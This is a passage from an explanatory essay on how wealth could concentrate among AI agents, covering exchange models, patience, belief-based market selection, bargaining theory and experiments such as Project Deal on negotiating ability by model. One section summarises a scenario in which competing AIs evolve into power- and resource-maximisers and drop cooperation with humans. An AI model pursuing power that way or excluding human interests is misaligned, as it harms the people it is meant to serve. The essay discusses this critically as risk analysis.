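| Stake a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth | Yes | One owner |
| Loser pays a fraction of its own wealth | No, the richer agent expects to lose | Unequal but stable |
| Fixed sum, and broke agents can still win | No, their partners expect to lose | Exponential, Gini coefficient 0.5 |
| Fixed sum, and broke agents leave | Yes | One owner |
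| Constant reward in proportion to holdings | Yes, expected shares stay constant | Shares settle |
| Geometrically growing reward in proportion to holdings | Yes, expected shares stay constant | One owner |

A fair coin guarantees very little about the final distribution. That distribution depends on whether the changes in shares fade before the poorer agents have lost nearly everything, and on whether those agents have a way to regain shares.

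### Would real deals between agents behave like this?

The yard-sale model leaves out the usual reason to trade, which is that both sides gain. In the two-good bargain between agents with opposite tastes, each agent's value rose from 150 to 200. In the yard-sale model, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and if they exchange things of equal value, neither agent's wealth changes. Its results therefore show the effects of pricing errors without the benefits of trade.

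The model also leaves out production and income. In a 2006 critique quoted in *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011), the economists Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod objected that models of pure exchange can't realistically describe how an industrial economy generates income. The physicist McCauley wrote in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"* that he had long made much of the same criticism, though he disagreed with part of the proposed remedy.

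Defenders answer that fixing total wealth is less restrictive than it seems. *Kinetic models of immediate exchange* (2015) argues that these models can represent an economy where all agents produce and consume in the same way. If everyone's wealth doubles, for example, their shares stay the same.

But growth doesn't have to be uniform. In a version that Greenberg and Gao describe, each agent receives new wealth in proportion to its existing wealth raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, an agent with four times as much wealth receives four times as much of the growth, and wealth still condenses. If λ is ½, it receives only twice as much, and the distribution stays spread out. So production can prevent condensation if poorer agents' share of the growth is larger than their share of existing wealth.

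For the yard-sale result to apply to artificial agents, their pricing errors would have to be a roughly constant fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, even as that agent became very poor. The errors would also have to favour each side about equally, or favour the richer one. If the poorer agent wins slightly more often, it can escape. With a chance p of winning, its wealth holds steady in the typical case when

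(1 + β)^p × (1 − β)^(1−p) = 1.

Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, found that wealth can condense even when the poorer party's average return is positive. If each deal stakes 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, that agent needs to win about 55% of the time to keep its typical wealth from shrinking. If it wins 53% of the time, it gains 1.2% per deal on average, but its typical wealth still shrinks.

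The table shows how the size of the errors affects the speed of the decline and the odds needed to stop it. The middle column is for a poorer agent that wins half its deals and always meets richer partners.

| Error, as a share of the poorer agent's wealth | Deals until it has lost half its wealth | Chance of winning needed to stop the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 | 55% |
| 5% | about 550 | 51.25% |
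| 1% | about 14,000 | 50.25% |
| 0.1% | about 1.4 million | 50.025% |

Software agents can make very many deals. At one deal a second, errors of 1% would halve the poorer agent's wealth in about four hours, and errors of 0.1% would take 16 days. But when the errors are small, a tiny advantage or a little outside income is enough to keep the poorer agent from declining. Even with stakes of 20%, gaining about 2% of its wealth per deal would keep it from getting poorer in the typical case, though it could still fall behind a partner whose wealth grew faster.

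The model is therefore a poor match for an agent that spends a small part of a regular budget on processor-hours at posted prices. It fits better when agents with no other income repeatedly risk a fixed fraction of their wealth on things that are hard to value, such as untested datasets or shares in one another's projects. Sugarscape, where neighbours bargained separately over sugar and spice, had some of the same price errors, but its agents could also gather food. If one agent consistently negotiates better than the others, the errors tend to favour it, so luck isn't the main cause of the inequality.

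Greenberg and Gao report that when agents can trade only with their neighbours on a network, wealth ends up with several locally rich agents instead of one. Each can dominate its own neighbourhood without meeting the others.

### How well the models fit real wealth data

The best evidence for these models comes from data on household wealth. *The Affine Wealth Model* (Li, Boghosian and Li, 2016) adds redistribution, an advantage for the richer party and the possibility of debt to the yard-sale model. Its predictions differed from 27 years of US Survey of Consumer Finances data by less than 0.16% on average. Polk and Boghosian fitted the same model to 14 European countries and found them all close to the threshold at which one household would begin to hold a finite share of all wealth.

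These results support the extended model much more than the basic one. Without redistribution, the yard-sale model predicts a Gini coefficient near 1, while additive exchange gives 0.5. Greenberg and Gao list wealth coefficients for ten large economies around 2000, ranging from 0.55 in China to 0.80 in the United States.

A close fit also doesn't prove that pricing errors caused the inequality. Li and colleagues chose the strengths of redistribution, advantage and debt to match the data, and other processes might produce a similar curve. Greenberg and Gao conclude that such research hasn't yet identified which processes in market economies produce the observed distributions. The data are also weakest for the very rich. Polk and Boghosian note that the US survey leaves out households with more than $100 million, although the fits added the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans.

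Following individual agents over time would be a stronger test than comparing the distribution of wealth in any one year. This is because in additive exchange, poor agents keep becoming rich and rich agents poor, while in the yard-sale model without redistribution, an agent that has fallen far behind has less and less chance of catching up.

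## Can a difference in values alone decide who ends up rich?

In standard economic models, a difference in values alone can decide who ends up rich. If two agents have the same skill, starting wealth and luck, the more patient one will still end up with nearly everything. Unlike in the yard-sale model, where chance determines which of several equal agents gets rich, anyone who knew how patient each agent was could predict the winner. Differences in belief have much the same effect.

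### Patience and saving

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, which is how much an agent values satisfaction in the next period compared with the same satisfaction now. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.99, so it values next period's satisfaction at 99% of today's, and another has a discount factor of 0.95. Both start with 100, earn the same return on their savings, and get satisfaction each period equal to the logarithm of what they spend.

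With logarithmic utility, an extra unit of spending is worth 1/c to an agent that already spends c. If the agent saves that unit instead, it will have R units next period, where R is the return. Those are worth βR/c′ to it today, where β is its discount factor and c′ is what it will spend next period. The agent can't improve its plan when the two values are equal, which means that

c′ = βR × c.

Its spending therefore grows by a factor of βR each period. If it always saves the same fraction s of its wealth, its wealth and spending grow by a factor of sR, so s must equal β. In the main example of *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), each trader follows this rule, consuming a fraction 1 − β of its wealth and investing the rest.

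The patient agent spends 1% of its wealth each period and the impatient one spends 5%. Since both earn the same return, the ratio of their wealth after t periods is (0.99/0.95)^t. The patient agent holds about 89% of the total after 50 periods and 98% after 100.

The impatient agent hasn't made a mistake. It spends 5 in the first period while the patient agent spends 1, and it spends more in each of the first 40 periods. Its wealth can also grow even as its share shrinks. It grows by 0.7% per period if each unit saved returns 1.06 units, but falls by about 2% if each unit returns 1.03.

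In a whole economy, the return also depends on how much everyone saves. The economist Hayashi notes that the return falls as capital accumulates, because each extra unit of capital adds less to production. The most patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, stops adding to its capital when βR = 1, which is a return of about 1.01. At that return, the agent with a discount factor of 0.95 loses about 4% of its wealth every period.

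Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, conjectured that society would divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that this division is the economy's steady state if households' discount factors differ and stay constant. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that, in Ramsey's own version of the model, the economy always reaches this state when households can't borrow. The most patient household owns everything after a finite time, and the outcome is efficient.

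The impatient households in these models can still live on their wages, and a software agent could do the same if it had paid work.

Wealth is less concentrated if new agents keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add newcomers that start with no wealth, and find that less patient agents can sometimes keep capital too. This is partly because the newcomers' need for capital keeps the return higher, which can make saving worthwhile even for less patient agents. Several agents can also stay wealthy if agents become less patient as they get richer, because the richest agent then starts to spend more.

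### Patience in bargaining

A patient agent can also get better terms in a single deal. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If one rejects an offer, both must wait a round for the next one.

Let x be the share that the patient agent keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that the impatient agent keeps when it does. The patient agent has to leave its partner just enough to make waiting pointless. The impatient agent could get y by waiting a round, which is worth 0.95y to it now, so 1 − x = 0.95y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = 0.99x. In general, if the first mover has a discount factor δ₁ and the other has δ₂, the first mover gets

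(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With these numbers, the patient agent gets 0.05/0.0595, or about 84%, if it moves first and 83% if the impatient agent does. They agree immediately in both cases. Even if they could exchange a thousand offers per period, the patient agent would still get about 84%, and who moved first would hardly matter.

The division is even more lopsided when each agent loses a fixed amount for every round of delay. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 processor-hours, and one loses 1 hour per round while the other loses 2. Rubinstein proved that the agent that loses less gets all 100 hours if it makes the first offer. If the other agent makes the first offer, it can keep only 1 hour, because its opponent would rather wait a round and take everything than accept less than 99.

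However, bargaining power makes the gap grow only if agents can save or invest what they win. If two agents divided 100 new hours every night at 84 to 16 and saved nothing, the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.34.

Rubinstein's formula also assumes that each side knows how patient the other is and cares only about its own share. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning also affected the outcome. A model that allowed for a bias against unfair offers fitted the players' behaviour. If the impatient agent had such a bias and would refuse anything below 40%, and its partner knew this, the partner would do better to offer 40% than to get nothing. The agent's dislike of unfair deals, which is also a value, would then more than double its share.

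### Bets between agents that disagree

Equally skilled agents can differ in their beliefs as well as their values, for example because they started from different assumptions and have seen little data. If they can bet on their disagreement, wealth tends to move to the agents whose beliefs are closer to the truth.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Agent A believes this, while Agent B believes the chance is 50%. They start with 100 each, are equally patient and have logarithmic utility. In each round, they stake everything they have saved. An agent with logarithmic utility does best by dividing its stake in proportion to its beliefs, so A puts 60 on heads and 40 on tails, and B puts 50 on each. For simplicity, the example leaves out what they spend between rounds, which is the same fraction of wealth for both.

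The total stake on heads is 110 out of 200. If the coin lands heads, the agents share the 200 in proportion to their stakes on heads, so A gets 109 and B gets 91. If it lands tails, A gets 89 and B gets 111. Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

In 200 typical rounds, the coin lands heads 120 times and tails 80 times. The ratio of A's wealth to B's is then 1.2^120 × 0.8^80, or about 56, so A holds about 98% of the wealth. Luck can still put B ahead if there are 110 heads or fewer, which happens about 9% of the time.

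A small disagreement shifts wealth much more slowly. If B believed the chance of heads was 59%, A would need about 19,000 typical rounds to reach 98% of the wealth. B's error would be a tenth as large, but the shift would take about a hundred times as long.

B could also learn from the coin. Suppose it starts out thinking every possible chance of heads is equally likely, and updates its belief after each toss using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It then holds about 8% of the wealth after 200 typical rounds, but only about 1% after 20,000. Although B's beliefs become very accurate, it never recovers what it lost while learning. More generally, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that among equally patient Bayesian learners, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and that this is enough to drive them out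 of the market.

### What market selection rewards

Economists call this process market selection. Armen Alchian, Milton Friedman and others argued in the 1950s that competition would leave mainly the firms that behaved as if they maximised profit, and later writers extended the idea to investors with accurate forecasts. Alchian wrote in 1950 that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*), so the winners only have to be better than the competitors they actually face.

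Blume and Easley began testing the argument mathematically in 1992. According to the summary in Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), they found that if all agents save by the same rule, those that maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually hold all the wealth. But if no agent does this, agents with inaccurate beliefs can survive, because an accurate agent can still bet badly. Sandroni then let agents choose how much to save, and found that among equally patient agents, those with accurate beliefs prosper and the others disappear from the market.

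*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to any Pareto efficient allocation in its model. As long as total wealth doesn't grow without limit, whether an agent survives in the long run depends only on its discount factor and beliefs, not on its attitude to risk.

The coin bets show why. B is convinced that about half the tosses in a very long series will be heads, and that 60% heads is almost impossible. It therefore trades away nearly all its wealth in the 60% case for more wealth in the cases it expects. A takes the other side of that trade, and because 60% of the tosses do come up heads, A ends up with nearly all the wealth.

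Patience and accuracy can substitute for each other. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley combine them in a survival index:

log β − Σ ρₛ log(ρₛ/ρᵢₛ).

ρₛ is the true probability of outcome s, and ρᵢₛ is the probability that agent i assigns to it. The sum is zero for an agent with accurate beliefs and about 0.02 for B. Any agent whose index is below the highest eventually loses its whole share.

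If A has a discount factor of 0.95 and B has one of 0.99, B gradually takes over. Its beliefs are still wrong, but its patience helps it about twice as much as its error hurts it. The table shows the winner's share in the three cases, for agents that start equal and see a typical series of tosses.

| Rounds | More patient agent, same beliefs | More accurate agent, same patience | Patient agent with wrong beliefs, against an accurate but impatient one |
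|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 50 | 89% | 73% | 74% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% | 89% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98% | 99% |

In the last case, prices end up wrong as well. The price of a bet on heads is an average of the agents' beliefs, weighted by how much each has invested, so it moves towards 50% as B's share of the invested money grows, although the true chance is 60%.

If two agents with different beliefs tie for the highest index, neither disappears. For example, two equally patient agents that put the chance of heads at 50% and about 69.5% are equally far from the truth by this measure. Wealth swings back and forth between them without settling, and each will at times hold almost all of it.

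### Merged agents settle the same bets

If agents with different beliefs merge, an efficient successor still has to favour whichever of them predicts better. Critch (2017) proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* for two parties that build a machine to act for them both. After each observation, the machine multiplies the weight on each party's goal by the probability that party had given to the observation.

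If A and B merge with equal weights and their successor watches the coin, the ratio of their weights changes by the same factors, 1.2 and 0.8, as the ratio of their wealth did in the market. After 200 typical tosses, A's goal has about 98% of the weight, even if the coin has nothing to do with either goal. If each agent's utility is the square root of the hours spent on its goal, B's goal then gets about two minutes out of every 100 hours.

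Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain why two parties with different beliefs would both agree to a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half a cake is worth 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

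But they can't both be right. Whatever the true odds are, their average payoffs add up to 30, so at least one of them will average 15 or less. The bet is efficient only if each party judges it by its own beliefs. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a different way to judge welfare when beliefs differ, and find circumstances in which restricting trade is desirable.

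Critch's theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice thought Bob had seen useful evidence, she would change her forecast, or perhaps trade some of her weight for the evidence. Parties may also lie about their beliefs to get a larger share.

### Does competition favour agents that want wealth?

If competition rewards some values more than others, it might eventually eliminate the rest. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* is a well-known statement of this fear. In a keynote in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described how it might apply to AI. In his scenario, agents that can quickly copy themselves compete until they have no resources to spare, and those that spend resources on anything except growth fall behind. Eventually, all the survivors are identical agents that maximise power and resources.

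Millidge doubts that competition has to end this way. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species survive. When one type of organism becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits the common type's advantage. Competition also favours cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. On this account, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because they helped people cooperate, and competing AIs might develop something similar.

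Some readers objected that agents can cooperate without valuing cooperation. One argued that a strategic AI would drop a cooperative habit as soon as it stopped being useful. Others said that AIs might cooperate only among themselves, and one pointed to how humans have treated other species. Millidge largely agreed, replying that competition can produce good values but doesn't always, and that cooperation between AIs doesn't have to include humans.

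The economic models support part of the fear, but not its simplest form. For one thing, an agent that only maximises its expected wealth tends to go bankrupt. When A and B start equal, the price of a bet on heads is 0.55, so each unit staked on heads returns 1.09 on average. A small third trader that maximised its expected wealth would therefore stake everything on heads in every round. It would lose everything at the first tails, so it would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximise their expected discounted dividends will similarly almost surely fail in a finite time, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

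In these models, what an agent wants wealth for doesn't affect how fast its wealth grows. An agent that saves to plant forests in the distant future grows as rich as one that saves because it likes being rich, if both save the same amount and bet equally well. But an agent that spends more now to plant forests falls behind. An agent that never spends anything would hold 73% of the wealth after 100 periods against an agent that spends 1% per period, and over 99% after 500.

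In these models, competition therefore reduces the share of total wealth held by agents that spend on the present, whether selfishly or generously. An agent that helps people today loses wealth share to one that plans to help people later, and also to one that will never help anyone. But if returns are high enough, its own wealth and the help it gives can keep growing. Its declining share matters most when agents bid against one another for things in fixed supply, such as land.

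Blume and Easley show that tastes matter if the economy keeps growing, because survival then also depends on how quickly an agent's satisfaction levels off as it gets richer. Suppose A still has logarithmic utility, but B's utility is the square root of what it consumes, which levels off more slowly. By their formula, if the economy grows by more than about 4% per round, B will eventually have nearly all the consumption despite its wrong belief about the coin. In a fast-growing economy of AI agents, this would favour those whose satisfaction levels off most slowly.

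Millidge's more hopeful account also depends on agents having roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. He notes that an agent can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all the others together. But equality is hard to maintain if the agents differ in patience. If one agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and nine agents with a discount factor of 0.95 all start with equal wealth, the patient agent holds more than the other nine combined after 54 periods.

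### When the patient and accurate don't win

Accurate agents profit from others' mistakes only if they can bet against them. Blume and Easley give an example in which one trader knows that an asset will double in value each period and another wrongly expects it to triple. Their shared utility function makes them save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves 25% of its wealth and the optimist saves 37.5%. The asset doubles for both, so the optimist's wealth rises by 50% relative to the accurate trader's each period. If they are equal in period 1, the optimist holds about 97% of their combined wealth by period 10. If the accurate trader could bet that the asset wouldn't triple, the optimist's share would shrink toward zero instead.

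Economists call markets incomplete when agents can't make every such bet. Coury finds that in incomplete markets a range of beliefs survives, some of them permanently wrong, however patient the agents are. Real markets for software agents are likely to be incomplete. For example, an agent that thinks a rival overestimates a dataset's value may have no way to bet that the rival is wrong.

The calculations also assume that agents go on indefinitely. Under logarithmic utility, an agent with n periods left, counting the current one, spends a fraction

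(1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ)

of its wealth now, if it doesn't care what happens to the remainder when it stops. With ten periods left, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 spends about 10%, which is twice as much as an agent that expects to run forever with a discount factor of 0.95. It spends less than 5% only if it has more than about 22 periods left. A short-lived agent therefore has little reason to accumulate wealth, however patient it is.

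Most software agents don't choose their own saving rate. If an owner gives an agent a fixed monthly budget and takes back whatever is left, the agent's wealth can't compound. The profit may still build up in the owner's account, where the owner's patience determines how quickly it grows. A regular budget also keeps an agent with poor forecasts from running out of money permanently.

Some agents have goals that require only limited wealth. An agent that wants to translate one archive has no use for money after it finishes, however patient it is.

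## How much more does a stronger agent get?

When two agents have the same values and beliefs, one can still end up with more if it is better at finding and closing deals. In the main experiments that measured this advantage in money, people with a stronger language model got prices about 1% to 14% better on average. Whether that makes anyone rich depends mostly on how often they trade, how thin their margins are and what they do with the proceeds.

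### An office market with two models

In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking with anyone.

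Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners then met to exchange the goods.

The table compares how Opus and Haiku users did. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

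| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so these differences are 12% to 13% of the mean price. Some differences were much larger. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

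In the real market, the average participant sold about 2.7 items and bought about 2.7. At that rate, the price differences would be worth about $14 to someone with Opus, not counting any gain from the extra deals.

### Separating the model from the goods

To estimate the price differences, Anthropic fitted an equation to all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = item's usual price + market's general price level + a × S + b × B.

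S is 1 if the seller's agent used Opus and 0 if it used Haiku, and B is defined the same way for the buyer's agent. The estimates were a = 2.68 and b = −2.45. The equation gives each item its own usual price, so the estimates come from comparing prices for the same item, such as a snowboard, across markets.

Suppose an Opus agent buys a lamp in both mixed markets and pays $15 when Opus sells it but $12 when Haiku does. If prices are otherwise the same in the two markets, this suggests that using Opus instead of Haiku is worth $3 to the seller. The all-Opus markets don't allow this comparison, but they help to show what each item usually sells for.

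Anthropic assigned the models at random, so Opus users weren't systematically keener to trade or more likely to own better things. But the completed deals weren't a random sample. If Opus was better at finding eager buyers, part of the $2.68 came from that, and the figure overstates how much more Opus would get from a given buyer.

The estimates are also imprecise. Their p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers.

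Opus sellers got a raw average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the equation's $2.45 estimate for the effect of the buyer's model, so much of it may come from differences in which items were sold.

Anthropic estimates that an item's price rises by $2.68 when the seller switches from Haiku to Opus and falls by $2.45 when the buyer does. Each side therefore has a reason to pay for the better model, but if both switch, the price rises by only 23 cents.

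Some of the extra deals may also be ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. If an Opus agent and a Haiku agent both want the same bike and the Opus agent gets it, the Opus user has one more deal and the Haiku user has one fewer. A comparison within a mixed market can't show how many of the extra deals would have happened if everyone had used Opus.

The setting was also unusually gentle. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

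### Instructions and awareness

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, its sale price or the price the agent paid when buying. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

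Instructions may still matter. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

Participants didn't seem to notice which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties and 1 and 7 mean unfair to one of them. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

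With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a modest preference. But if people often can't tell that a weaker agent is costing them money, they have little reason to replace it, and competition between companies that sell agents won't narrow the gap much.

### A good bargain on the wrong book

A strong negotiator can still buy the wrong thing. One agent in Project Deal bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned.

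Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped with one another so that everyone could take home a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's. The agent and its user agreed about which of two books was better in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

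Even when agents are right 61% of the time, they can agree to swaps that leave one or both of their users worse off. Suppose each of two agents has an independent 61% chance of being right that its user will prefer the new book. Both users gain in 37% of swaps (0.61²), both lose in 15%, and one gains while the other loses in the remaining 48%.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users. It then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

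These reruns are better evidence on that point than Project Deal's two mixed markets, because repetition averages out much of the luck in who meets whom. But repetition doesn't correct for whatever is unusual about the participants, who again all worked for Anthropic.

### Unequal models in larger deals

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle in a simulation over real cars, electronics and homes. They gave both sides the retail price, but gave only the buyer its budget and only the seller the wholesale cost. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared deals in which both sides used it with deals in which one side used a weaker model.

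| Weaker model | Price it paid as buyer | Price it received as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% higher | 14.1% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% higher | 6.9% lower |

When a price falls, the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. If a shop buys an item for $80 and usually sells it for $100, a 9.5% lower price cuts its profit from $20 to $10.50. The percentages are uncertain, however, because they come from only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive homes probably strongly influence the result.

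In this experiment, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, the effects were of similar size for buyers and sellers. The difference may be because Zhu and colleagues' sellers had a profit margin that a weak model could give away, while in Project Deal people on both sides had set their own limits.

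The agent that gets the best prices doesn't always make the most money. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest at holding prices up as a seller and pushing them down as a buyer, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 balanced price and number of sales better, and it made the highest total profit of any model as a seller, 13.3 times GPT-3.5's.

Weak agents also exceeded their users' budgets more often. Qwen2.5-7B had an overspending rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was worst when the budget was low, so it did the most harm to users with the least to spend.

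Agents with larger budgets tended to accept any price they could afford, and some told the seller how much they had. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since an agent with little money can complete only cheap purchases. But if some of it reflects weaker bargaining, richer users may overpay, which would slightly reduce inequality between them and poorer users.

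The models in this experiment are now obsolete. But when Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 against one another, the larger ones got better deals in both roles. Project Deal, which used newer systems and real goods, found a similar advantage for a larger model. The gap probably depends on the agents' relative ability rather than their absolute ability.

### When a small edge makes someone rich

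A better price on every deal doesn't necessarily make wealth more and more unequal. Suppose two people each sell one item a week and save all the money. One gets $20 each time. The other uses a stronger agent and gets $22.68, as in Project Deal. The second person is $139 ahead after a year and about $1,390 ahead after ten years, but always has 13% more than the first, so the Gini coefficient of their savings stays at 0.03.

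If they have to buy the items before they can sell them, the same $2.68 matters more:

| Cost of each item | Weekly savings with the weaker agent | Weekly savings with the stronger agent | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20.00 | $22.68 | 0.03 |
| $10 | $10.00 | $12.68 | 0.06 |
| $18 | $2.00 | $4.68 | 0.20 |
| $20 | $0.00 | $2.68 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the person with the weaker agent never saves anything, so the Gini coefficient reaches its maximum for two people. A small edge is therefore most dangerous in businesses with thin margins, where it can determine who makes a profit.

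A bargaining advantage compounds when traders put their profits into larger deals. Suppose two merchants start with equal wealth, spend all of it on goods, resell them and repeat. One bargains better and makes 5% on each round, while the other makes 4%. The better bargainer holds 72% of their combined wealth after 100 rounds, 92% after 250 and 99% after 500. The same process favours patient agents, except that their wealth grows faster because they save more.

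Several things can stop this growth. A merchant that trades in used bikes will eventually run out of cheap ones to buy, however much money it has. Its owner may withdraw the profits each month. The weaker merchant can also switch to a better model, or avoid negotiation by dealing with shops that charge everyone the same price.

Gains had almost no chance to compound in Project Deal, because the market lasted a week and people had a limited number of belongings to sell. The results show that one person can gain more than another from the same market, but not that the gap would keep growing.

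A stronger agent also has to save the user more than it adds in cost. If it costs $5 more per purchase and gets a price 2% lower, it is worth using only for purchases above $250. The lower price saves 80 cents on a $40 shopping basket and $1,000 on a $50,000 car. Richer people make more large purchases, so they would benefit more from the stronger agent even if it cost everyone the same.

### Unequal agents and unequal people

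Sharp and colleagues argue that gaps in access to agents differ from earlier technological divides, partly because a person can delegate work to many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents also compete directly with each other, so if a seller upgrades its negotiating agent, you may pay more even though your own agent hasn't changed.

Using more agents can make up for each one being weaker, up to a point. Suppose shops charge anything from $80 to $120 for the same item, with every price in between equally likely. An agent that checks one shop pays $100 on average. If three agents each check a different shop, the lowest price averages $90, a saving of $10. With nine agents it averages $84, and with nineteen it averages $82, so the last ten agents save only another $2. If the agents are so alike that they all check the same shop, the extra ones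 save nothing. Sharp and colleagues similarly report that returns can fall steeply when agents are very alike.

A company with better agents may be able to widen its lead. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which improve its service and attract more users, who provide more data. Larger firms can also run more agents. But if strong agents become cheap and widely available, a new company may be able to do work that once required a large staff, making it easier to compete with the dominant firm.

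Even with equal access to agents, people could get unequal results, because some know more about what to ask for and how to check the work. Sharp and colleagues also expect people with fewer alternatives to depend more on their agents, so an unreliable agent or an interrupted service would hurt them more.

They expect many people to have basic agents, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses. One response they discuss is universal basic agency, which would guarantee everyone an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. Project Deal gives some support for aiming at a minimum standard, because people with Haiku got worse prices but their agents still found them buyers and sellers.

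*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another proposal, to let agents deal only with others of similar capability. This would protect weak agents from strong ones, but it could prevent worthwhile trades. A Haiku user who wants the only bike for sale is probably better off paying an Opus seller $2.68 extra than not getting the bike.

### What cheap agents could do for consumers

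Companies have an advantage over most of their customers even without AI agents. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, made this point in comments that Cowen published in October 2026. A company can spend months designing an offer that a customer considers for a few seconds, such as overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. A personal agent could compare that insurance with an ordinary policy every time. Collison expects agents to make people somewhat more rational in dealing with companies, and to reward companies that make better products.

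On this view, even a mediocre agent may help its user a lot if the user would otherwise do no research. Project Deal and the experiment by Zhu and colleagues both compared weak agents with strong ones, so neither measured this benefit.

Collison isn't sure who would gain overall. One of his examples is that people who forget to cancel subscriptions now subsidise those who remember. Suppose a service has 80 active users, who each cost it $10 a month, and 20 people who have forgotten about it and cost it nothing. It can break even by charging all 100 people $8 a month. If everyone gets an agent that cancels unused subscriptions, the price rises to $10 and the forgetful people each save $8.

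But if only ten of the forgetful people have agents, the other 90 subscribers have to cover the $800, so the price rises to $8.89. The ten without agents now pay more for something they don't use. Agents can therefore reduce companies' advantage over consumers as a group while making some consumers worse off.

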